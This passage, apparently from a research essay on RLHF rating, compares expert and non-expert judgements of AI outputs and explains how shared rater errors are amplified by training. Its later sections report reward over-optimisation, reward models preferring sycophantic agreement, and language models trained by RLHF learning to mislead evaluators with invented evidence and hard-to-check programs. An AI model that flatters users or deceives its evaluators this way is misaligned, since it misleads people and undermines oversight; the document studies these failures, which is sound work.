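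Checks on raters have to include ordinary, difficult items. Golden questions have very certain answers, which usually makes them easy, so passing them shows only that the rater was paying attention or used a chatbot that got them right. Only comparison with a specialist's marks on a random sample of the real work can show whether the rater notices a subtle error in a proof or a medical answer.

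## Non-experts and experts rating the same AI outputs

The most direct way to test whether non-experts can replace experts is to have both rate the same outputs. Few public collections allow this comparison, because many give each item to only one group of raters or publish only the combined result. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, checked 13 collections and found only one that met every requirement for comparing two groups item by item. In the comparisons that exist, agreement between non-experts and experts ranges from almost none to close.

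### Early results at OpenAI

When OpenAI first trained language models on human choices, its paid labellers often disagreed with its researchers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives figures from a project by Ziegler and colleagues, in which people chose the best of four texts. Researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with labellers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task.

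For the next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions and gave them feedback on their work. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of choices between two summaries, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

Guessing gives 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two, so the raw figures aren't comparable. It is fairer to ask how far each figure gets from guessing (0%) to perfect agreement (100%):

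| | Labellers with researchers | Researchers with each other |
|---|---|---|
| First project, four options | 17% or 28% | 47% |
| Second project, two options | 54% | 46% |

Researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, but the labellers improved a lot. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that non-experts can learn a standard if the people who set it are available to explain it.

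On part of the training data, the majority choice of three labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. Researchers agreed with each other 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. Their agreement reached 95% when they discussed the summaries first.

### Crowdworkers and specialists in MultiPref

MultiPref covers answers from six models, with two crowdworkers and two specialists judging each comparison. Jha (2026) used these judgements in *Whose Gold?* to compare the two groups. The two specialists disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time about whether the first answer was better, the second was better or they were tied, which complicates comparing them with the crowdworkers.

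Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons, 28% of the total, where the two specialists agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. In the remaining disagreements, one pool preferred an answer and the other called a tie.

Using all the comparisons requires a rule for split pools, and the result depends heavily on that rule. If a split counts as a tie, the pools choose opposite winners on 2.5% of comparisons. If the rule instead awards every split to one of the answers, the figure is 29.8%. The 2.5% is consistent with the 9.2% because it is the same 265 or so reversals divided by a larger total.

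These differences may not mean that specialists notice things crowdworkers miss. Suppose that every rater in both pools has a 66% chance of choosing the better answer, a 16% chance of choosing the worse one and an 18% chance of calling a tie. Any two raters then disagree 51% of the time. When two pairs of raters each agree internally, the pairs choose opposite winners in 9% of cases and give different labels in 21%. Two identical pools can therefore produce results very close to what Jha found.

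Real comparisons vary in difficulty, and pairs of raters agree mostly on the easy ones, so noise probably produces fewer reversals than in this example. Some of the 9.2% may well reflect a real difference between the pools. To measure that difference, a researcher would need to know how often two pairs of specialists reverse each other, but MultiPref has only one pair of specialists for each comparison.

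Jha's second dataset comes close to such a test. The creators of MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, and experts they had recruited judged some of the same answers. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. Neither group consisted of crowdworkers, but they chose opposite winners about as often as MultiPref's crowdworkers and specialists did.

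The pools disagreed just as often when the models were further apart in quality, which seems to be evidence against noise as the explanation for their disagreement. In Jha's figures, their labels differed on 48.1% of comparisons in the third with the smallest quality gaps, 50.3% in the middle third and 51.4% in the third with the largest gaps.

However, a large gap between two models doesn't guarantee a large gap between two particular answers. In the study of nine models described earlier, differences between models accounted for only 7.4% of the variation in usefulness. The percentages are also about twice the 23.6% above, so they must include comparisons where the raters in a pool were split and a rule picked the pool's label. Many of those labels are close to arbitrary, which would hide a trend. The flat result is therefore weak evidence that specialists and crowdworkers have different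 standards.

### How averages hide disagreement

Both pools ranked the six models in the same order. A model's win rate is an average over thousands of comparisons, so disagreements that raise it offset disagreements that lower it. For example, if the pools choose opposite winners in 92 of a model's 1,000 comparisons, with specialists favouring the model in 48 of those and crowdworkers favouring it in 44, its win rate differs by only 0.4 percentage points between the pools.

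In MultiPref, switching from specialists to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. Two models ranked next to each other swap places only if their changes differ by more than the gap between them. That difference had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and the gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping.

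With more models in the same range of win rates, the gaps shrink but the changes don't. Jha estimated how often switching pools would alter a ranking of evenly spaced models:

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

The six real models weren't evenly spaced, and one pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance that the ranking would change must have been higher than 28%. The same calculation with the actual gaps gives about 60%, so the identical rankings were partly luck.

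A developer who only wants to know which of a few models is best can probably use either expert or non-expert ratings, though rating errors cancel out only if they don't consistently favour some models over others. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so a stable ranking of models doesn't show that its training labels are sound.

### Human and machine translation

Research on machine translation shows the effect of errors that favour one side. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers and professional translators rate translations of news articles from English into German and from Chinese into English, using the same scale from 0 to 6. Each language pair had ten sets of translations, two or three of them by humans. All the raters were native speakers of the language they were reading.

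| Average ratings | Crowdworkers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, human | 5.04 to 5.31 | 4.32 to 5.16 |
| English to German, machine | 4.85 to 5.11 | 3.32 to 3.95 |
| Chinese to English, human | 5.03 to 5.09 | 4.29 to 4.34 |
| Chinese to English, machine | 4.83 to 5.11 | 3.89 to 4.03 |

The professionals rated every human translation above every machine translation. In German, the average gap between human and machine translations was 1.1 points for the professionals and 0.2 for the crowdworkers. In English, the crowdworkers' favourite was a machine system that the professionals ranked seventh out of ten.

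The professionals gave three ratings per passage and the crowdworkers only one, but each average covers more than 1,400 passages, so noise can't explain gaps this large. A second group of professionals marked every error instead of giving an overall rating, and also ranked all the human translations first.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes an earlier study with similar results. Across 11 languages, crowdworkers gave machine translations higher marks than professionals did and made very few corrections. The researchers attributed this to non-professionals missing the subtle differences that make one translation more suitable than another.

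These translation systems are old, and current ones make fewer mistakes. But the remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot, which may make the problem worse for non-experts.

### SummEval's two panels

The most extreme result comes from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), the collection that passed Narayanan's check. In it, 16 systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. Five crowdworkers and three experts rated each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The experts had all written academic work on summarisation. The crowdworkers had approval rates of at least 97% and earned an average of $12 an hour.

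The crowdworkers agreed well with each other. Narayanan calculates a reliability of 0.82 to 0.83 for their average ratings and 0.71 to 0.96 for the experts' averages. Yet the correlation between the two panels' averages was only 0.01 to 0.07. With reliabilities this high, noise in the ratings can't explain such a low correlation.

Some individual ratings are just as puzzling. The experts gave one well-written summary full marks on everything, while the crowdworkers' averages were between 3.4 and 3.8. Another summary contained factual errors, and the experts gave it 2.0 for consistency, but the crowdworkers gave it 3.4.

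Fabbri and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers formed one overall impression and used it for all four ratings. That could explain why their ratings of individual qualities don't match the experts'. But Narayanan finds that the crowdworkers' overall ratings also have a correlation of only 0.07 with the experts' overall ratings.

Narayanan found that which system wrote the summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The article being summarized explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, so they may have been responding partly to the story, perhaps to how clear or interesting it was.

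But the article and the system together explain less than a fifth of the variation in the crowdworkers' average ratings, so the crowdworkers must have agreed about individual summaries for some other reason. Narayanan ruled out summary length as that reason.

A data error could also produce this pattern. If someone had attached each article's crowd ratings to the wrong summaries of that article, the five crowdworkers would still agree with each other and their ratings would still vary by article, but the ratings would no longer be related to which system wrote the summary or to the experts' ratings. There is no direct evidence of such a mistake, but Narayanan's checks on the data wouldn't have detected it.

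The two panels also worked differently. The experts did a second round, in which they saw each other's scores and reconsidered those that were far apart. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers rated once, without seeing anyone else's scores, and reached 0.49, which was higher than the experts' first-round agreement. The second round probably makes the experts look more consistent, but correcting outliers seems unlikely to have removed a correlation with the crowdworkers.

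Narayanan concludes that the two panels aren't interchangeable and that the data don't show which is right. SummEval is therefore poor evidence that crowdworkers can't judge summaries, especially since OpenAI's labellers did so well at a similar task. It is better evidence that high reliability doesn't guarantee validity, because a developer couldn't have spotted a problem from how well the crowdworkers agreed with each other.

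### Replies to people in distress

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. People wrote the replies, but chatbots now often have to write similar ones. Three experts and a varying number of crowdworkers answered 21 kinds of question about the replies, such as how far the supporter had validated the other person's emotions.

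Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The median was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between crowdworkers and experts. Their discussion gives the second figure as 0.20, but the median of the individual results they list is 0.33. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding.

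The crowdworkers who rated one set of conversations had an hour of training but were still less consistent than the experts. Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings didn't close the gap either, though there were typically only about three to average.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied replies by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to Reddit users who were venting or asking for advice. They looked for three behaviours: soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's own view of events or of other people. Endorsement can be appropriate, but it can also strengthen a distressed person's mistaken belief. Two raters from a university counselling programme marked 60 replies, and about three members of the public rated each one. Agreement was as follows, with 1 again meaning perfect agreement:

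| | Expert with expert | One layperson with another | Lay average with expert average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

Laypeople using a rubric that told them what to look for spotted, by majority vote, 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both experts had identified. When they rated only how helpful the replies were, they gave nearly the same marks to replies written in the style of a friend and of a therapist, although the friend-style replies generally contained more endorsement. A developer who collected only preferences would probably not notice this difference in endorsement.

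More lay raters might still help here. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if a single layperson's ratings have a reliability of 0.08, the average of three laypeople has a reliability of only 0.21. The average of two experts has a reliability of 0.57, so the two averages should agree at no more than about 0.34. The observed agreement of 0.41 is slightly above that. Laypeople may therefore recognise the same thing as the experts, but very inconsistently, in which case averaging more of their ratings would reduce the inconsistency. The estimate of 0.34 is rough because the experts' true agreement on endorsement could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

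### Cases where non-experts matched

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) found a much closer match in a study of German TikTok comments. Crowdworkers judged whether each comment was hostile to immigrants. An expert then judged 120 of the comments without seeing the crowdworkers' labels and agreed with their majority label on 88.3%. Agreement rose to 96.3% on comments where the crowdworkers were unanimous.

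The design of the task probably mattered. In a pilot, crowdworkers answered a single question about hostility and barely agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.175. The researchers then split the question in two, asking first whether the comment was about immigrants or immigration, and then whether it portrayed them negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49. The team also used a qualification test, which six of the eight applicants passed.

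The expert agreed with individual crowdworkers more than the crowdworkers agreed with each other (0.65 compared with 0.47). You would expect this if the crowdworkers understood what to look for and made independent errors, which is also when a majority vote works best. But only one expert took part, and people who read German well already have most of the knowledge needed to recognise a hostile comment.

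*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports another close match between experts and crowdworkers, on film and product reviews written by people. Both groups checked whether each review's existing label, positive or negative, was correct. They reached opposite conclusions on only 5% to 8% of reviews, not counting those where either group failed to agree internally. The experts agreed with each other on 79% of reviews.

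However, crowdworkers can disagree with other coders even on simple labelling tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowdworkers repeated labelling tasks from 14 published papers. Their agreement with the original human coders averaged 0.20 on Krippendorff's alpha. Language models averaged 0.33 and did better than the crowdworkers in 11 of the 14 papers.

In several of these studies, AI ratings agreed with experts' ratings more closely than crowdworkers' did. In Kumar and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median agreement of 0.60 with experts, compared with 0.33 for crowdworkers. On SummEval, Narayanan's largest AI judge correlated with the experts at 0.43 to 0.61. On MultiPref, however, the three models Jha tested agreed with crowdworkers more often than with specialists, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Jha suspects, but couldn't check, that these models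 had learned from crowdworkers' preferences.

Non-experts agreed well with experts only on ordinary reading (summaries, social media comments and reviews). Comparisons seem to be scarce in the fields where expertise matters most, such as law, programming and physical medicine. MultiPref matched specialists to their subjects, but Jha doesn't report the results by subject. The evidence so far therefore doesn't show whether a crowd could judge a contract or a diagnosis, and the translation results are a reason to doubt it.

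### How well experts agree with each other

A non-expert's disagreement with an expert counts against the non-expert only if another expert would have agreed with the first. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies by four AI models to invented users with mental health problems. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm.

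The psychiatrists' single-rater reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, about the same as the laypeople's in Chi and colleagues' study. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised it only to between 0.22 and 0.56. As with student marks, a narrow spread of quality among the replies may have lowered these figures.

Jafari and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, but their figures show slightly more disagreement about replies to people with hallucinations. The differences between topics were modest. A typical score was 0.60 points from the psychiatrists' average for suicide and 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Still, it is worrying that experts agreed less about replies where a mistake could be fatal.

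Reliability was lowest for whether a reply was clear about the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for this, while another mostly gave 3, 4 or 5. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said a reply deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

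Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such scores gives a compromise that matches nobody's clinical judgement. This is a good reason not to average here, but they go too far in calling the conflict irreducible, because a company could decide whether its chatbot must identify itself as an AI and tell all raters to apply that rule. Other disagreements, such as whether a reply makes self-harm more likely, would be harder to settle with instructions.

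Experts can also give the same output a different score later. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who scored AI-written business proposals. When experts scored some of the proposals again after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, though the rest moved by one point. The sample of repeat scores may have been tiny, since all the reported percentages are multiples of 12.5%.

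A single expert's opinion is therefore an unreliable standard in fields like these. If two experts agree on only half of the comparisons, as in MultiPref, a non-expert who agrees with one of them half the time may be doing as well as anyone could. Researchers need at least two experts per item to measure how often experts agree. More are preferable, so that non-experts can be compared with the experts' average.

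### When the expert is the wrong standard

If the aim is to know whether a reply made someone feel understood, that person's rating should carry more weight than an expert's, even if the expert is perfectly consistent. In one of Kumar and colleagues' datasets, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. On six of the nine questions, crowdworkers' ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' ratings were. Kumar and colleagues warn that this may be because crowdworkers and support-seekers both rated generously.

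The three roles that Coyne distinguishes help to sort out these cases, because a rater's role affects whom to hire and how to treat disagreement. Evidence has two rows in the table, since it can be about a fact or about what the public believes:

| Role | Suitable raters | What to do when raters disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who can predict the designers' choices | Treat it as error and follow the designers |
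| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Treat it as error, usually by taking the majority |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | Record how many people hold each view |
| Authority | A representative sample, preferably chosen at random | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as a vote |

A developer can weigh a survey of public opinion against other evidence and overrule it. If it has instead given a representative group the authority to decide, it should follow the group's decision even if it disagrees, much as a government accepts the ruling of an independent agency it has set up.

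OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, a 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, to their own preferences. They generally turned away applicants for labelling work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. High agreement was the right test for labellers meant to apply the researchers' judgement, but it doesn't show that the labellers were right about anything except what the researchers wanted.

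In the same year, Anthropic instead let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't select them for agreement. Coyne classes this as evidence and describes the company as hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Screening for agreement with the designers would have defeated that purpose by removing people with independent judgement.

For questions of fact, Coyne considers agreement among raters a reasonable check on their work. SummEval suggests that agreement isn't enough, since its crowdworkers agreed with each other but not with the experts.

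Raters may disagree because they are unsure of their role. OpenAI told its labellers to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. One labeller might apply company policy, another their own values and a third what they think most people believe. Coyne suggests that such vague instructions partly explain why raters often agree so little.

A single reply can raise all these kinds of question, so Coyne recommends asking about them separately. For example, when a chatbot answers someone who is thinking of self-harm, the company should decide whether the chatbot must say that it is an AI, unless it has given that decision to a public body. Users are the best judges of whether they felt understood. Whether the reply makes self-harm more likely is a factual question on which clinicians have relevant knowledge, even if they disagree, so laypeople's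 ratings on this question most need checking against theirs.

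## Errors that raters share, and what training does with them

A shared error is one that many raters in a pool make on the same item. If five students all overlook the same gap in a proof, their average mark is too high, and five more students from the same course may well overlook it too. Averaging removes only the part of each rater's error that differs from the others'. In a class, shared errors result only in some wrong grades. But when developers use ratings to train a reward model and then train a language model to score well on it, the second step can turn a small shared error into a large one.

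### How many independent raters a group is worth

Suppose that each rater's error has a variance of σ², and that any two raters' errors on the same item have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of k errors consists of k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance for the mean:

Error variance of the mean = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Adding raters shrinks the second term but not the first. Independent raters would have an error variance of σ²/k, so a group of k raters with correlated errors is only as accurate as this many independent ones:

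Effective number of raters = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between raters' errors | Six raters are worth | 100 raters are worth | No number is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind and called them "remarkably low". In the earlier example of raters who partly judged answers by length, the correlation between raters' errors is one third. Even a thousand such raters are together no more accurate than three raters whose errors are equally large but independent.

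Measuring ρ requires expert marks or known answers, because it can't be inferred from agreement between raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that nobody has directly measured how strongly RLHF raters' judgements are correlated. They suggest that shared working conditions could cause such correlations, since many raters work for the same company under the same rules. If 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200, an illustrative correlation of 0.1 within each group would make them equivalent to about 48 independent raters.

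### Condorcet's jury theorem

People often justify majority votes with a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters choose independently between two options, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows. For example, if nine raters are each right 76% of the time, their majority vote is right 96% of the time.

Raters can easily break these conditions. Suppose that four-fifths of the pairs they compare are straightforward, and each rater gets 90% of those right. In the other fifth, the worse answer is more polished, and each rater gets only 20% right. Each rater is still right 76% of the time overall, but a majority of nine is now right only 80% of the time. The majority gets nearly all the straightforward pairs right, but it gets only 2% of the others right, compared with 20% for a single rater.

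Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among AI raters. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent errors.

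Kohli's figures for people are higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets. But the standard was the human majority's answer, so a mistake made by most people counted as correct. The comparison therefore can't show how many errors people share. It does suggest that replacing human raters with a panel of AI models won't remove shared errors, and that human raters who all consult chatbots may start to share the chatbots' errors too.

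### The mistakes that Hamburg students shared

In the Hamburg algorithms course, teaching assistants gave zero to some submissions that other students gave moderate or high marks. Sajjadi and colleagues looked at these submissions and found that the solution was typically wrong, but many of the students reviewing it had missed the error and often gave it full marks. These students had a sample solution and marking criteria that described common errors, which is more help than most people who rate AI outputs get.

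No aggregation rule could have detected these cases from the marks. Suppose six students mark two proofs, and each student gives both proofs the same mark (five give 1 and one gives 0.8). One proof is correct and the other has a flaw that all six missed. Any rule that computes grades from these marks must give both proofs the same grade, even if it adjusts for each student's severity and past accuracy. This helps explain why none of the complex rules beat the plain mean in that course.

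Sajjadi and colleagues suggest that peer grading may work better where marking depends on taste than where it depends on understanding. If so, the classroom evidence for replacing experts is weakest for technical AI outputs, where replacing them would save developers the most.

### Random and shared errors in a reward model

The main effect of random errors in preference labels is that a developer needs more data. Suppose raters would choose the better of two answers 70% of the time, but a fifth of the labels are then reversed at random. The better answer still wins 62% of comparisons (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%), so the reward model learns a smaller gap between the answers but still ranks them correctly. The developer needs about three times as many comparisons to detect the gap as reliably as without the reversals.

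Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested the effect of random noise with up to 300,000 comparisons. A large reward model replaced human raters, so they knew the "true" score of every answer. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices and used them to pick the best of many answers. The gain in true score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When they added noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels, the same kind of curve still fitted well, though slightly less closely. They suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the pattern becomes clear.

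The noise in this experiment was relatively harmless because it mostly reversed choices between answers of similar quality. The curve also shows that the gain grows slowly with more data. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

Collecting more data doesn't correct an error that raters share. If 60% of raters choose a long, slightly worse answer over a short, better one, a million labels will only give a more precise estimate of that 60%. A reward model that fits the data well will then score the long answer higher. The same applies when raters share a preference for confident answers or for answers that agree with the user.

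In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested public reward models for the last of these preferences. They used an existing set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 replies that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score.

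The reward models therefore preferred the correction on most questions but were wrong on a large minority. The test doesn't prove that human raters caused these errors, because it measured only the finished reward models. Shapira and colleagues, however, cite earlier evidence that people tend to prefer replies that match a user's views, even after accounting for truthfulness.

They also suggest that tendency may arise because raters find agreement more supportive, or because they hold the same mistaken belief as the user. Shared beliefs would be a particular problem with non-experts, who are more likely than specialists to hold a common misconception. Shapira and colleagues predict that the problem will be worst when the person who writes the question also rates the replies, but they haven't tested this.

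### Why training enlarges the error

A reward model with a small shared error might still be accurate enough to rank a set of existing answers. Training requires greater accuracy, because the language model changes to produce whatever scores highest.

In a simplified account of RLHF, training multiplies the model's original chance of giving each answer by exp(reward / λ), then rescales the chances to add up to 100%. λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but raters prefer the more flattering one 53% of the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that the reward model then scores the flattering answer 0.12 higher. With λ at 1, the trained model gives that answer 53% of the time, matching the raters' preference. This rises to 77% with λ at 0.1, and to over 99% with λ at 0.02.

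Training exaggerates real differences in quality as well as shared errors, so the errors matter most when the real differences are small. Suppose that the quality of answers and a shared error are independent and normally distributed, and that the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. When a developer selects high-scoring answers, 80% of the rise in score comes from better quality if quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, but only 50% does if that standard deviation is 0.5 points. Shared errors therefore do more damage when raters score similar answers from one model, and the raters are also less reliable.

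Shapira and colleagues tested this amplification by having a model write several replies to each question and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the share of kept replies that endorsed the user's mistake rose on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

In these simple examples, training wastes some effort on the shared error but doesn't necessarily make answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that it can. Like Aouad and colleagues, they used one reward model as the "gold standard" in place of people and trained other reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against the trained reward models, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n answers.

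The trained reward models' scores kept rising, but the gold-standard score rose at first and then fell. This is over-optimisation. For the best-of-n method, this formula fitted the gold-standard score well:

Gain in true score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance it is back to zero, although the reward model's own score has kept rising. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better true scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were little better than chance.

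Gao, Schulman and Hilton also explain why simple noise can't account for the fall. If the reward model's score equalled the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher-scoring answers would bring less improvement than expected but never a decline, so the errors must have been of another kind. For instance, longer answers might be slightly better within the range covered by the reward model's training data, but much worse when a language model makes them extremely long.

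The labels in this experiment always matched the gold standard, so the fall came from reward models generalising badly, not from mistaken raters. Human raters add a second source of error, because what they prefer is not always what is good. More comparisons can help a reward model predict raters' preferences, but even a model that predicted them perfectly would reproduce the raters' shared mistakes.

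Aouad and colleagues (2026) add a rule for how far to optimise. In their theory, the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies a modest increase. They tested the theory with an artificial standard of quality but have not yet tested it with human preferences.

### Answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on two tasks to test how the training affected human judgement. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a set problem. People then judged whether the outputs were correct, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. Those who judged the reading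 answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and those who judged the programs were students with Python experience.

Approval rose in every test, but correctness barely changed. People also accepted more of the wrong outputs:

| Task | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
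| Reading, with a general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the test, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people. Low effort doesn't explain it either, since evaluators earned more for correct judgements and spent at least as long on the outputs of the trained models. After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

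The second row also shows how training can reverse the benefit of a majority vote. The calculation here assumes, for simplicity, that people judge independently and that every wrong answer is equally convincing. Before training, a majority of five would approve 44% of the wrong answers, slightly fewer than one person would. After training, it would approve 84%, more than one person would.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training. In the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being right. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

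They then repeated the training in the second row of the table with complete passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, though it didn't fall.

The team didn't test the other settings because of wait times and cost, and they didn't repeat the human evaluations. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. They report that Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because human judges often have limited information too.

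The size of Wen and colleagues' effect is therefore a poor guide to ordinary training. But their reward models were in much the same position as a non-expert judging a specialist answer without the knowledge to check it. Together, the two studies suggest that training improves correctness when the judge can check an answer and the model can get it right. Wen and colleagues' results fit this, since models they trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less.

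Classrooms offer little evidence about this problem. A student writes an essay before seeing the marks and may get only a few more chances that term to learn what classmates like, whereas training adjusts a language model many times towards whatever its raters reward. Peer marks can therefore follow expert marks closely on work that nobody has optimised to please the markers, while similar raters judge a trained model's answers much less accurately.

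### Remedies for shared error

Rubrics have the best evidence from classrooms. In the American high school study, pupils with a concrete rubric predicted exam graders' scores about as well as their teachers did. But a rubric helps only if raters can recognise what it describes. The Chinese first-years had a rubric and still missed the same language mistakes, and the Hamburg students missed errors despite detailed criteria. Similarly, a crowdworker using a rubric to check the dose in a medical answer still needs to know the right dose.

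Modelling raters separately helps when they make different mistakes. It can preserve a specialist's objection, or the kind of legitimate disagreement that Chua and colleagues found in Malaysia. It does not help when all the raters miss the same error. In Kohli's study, weighting the AI judges by accuracy or estimating their individual error patterns closed at most 11% of the gap between actual voting and voting by independent judges, even when the method had access to the correct answers.

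Recruiting raters with different backgrounds could do more. If raters' errors within a pool correlate at 0.3, six raters from one pool are worth 2.4 independent raters. Three raters from each of two such pools would be worth 3.75 if errors in one pool were unrelated to errors in the other. That is a big assumption, because people from different backgrounds may all prefer a confident answer.

AI assistance can help raters check more than they could alone. Wen and colleagues' evaluators wrote only a few tests for each program, while the full set averaged 34, so a tool that wrote harder tests might have exposed many of the faulty programs. Researchers have also had AI criticise answers, split up tasks or debate both sides, but Wen and colleagues note that most of this work hadn't tested the methods on subtle, misleading errors. A detector that used a model's internal activity spotted deliberately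 planted faults in code almost perfectly, but did little better than guessing on their trained model. An assistant that only offers an opinion may also lead every rater to make the same mistake.

Developers can also subtract a known bias from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. They haven't tested it in training, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. To use the penalty, developers need a reliable way to detect agreement, and they can only penalise a bias that someone has already noticed.

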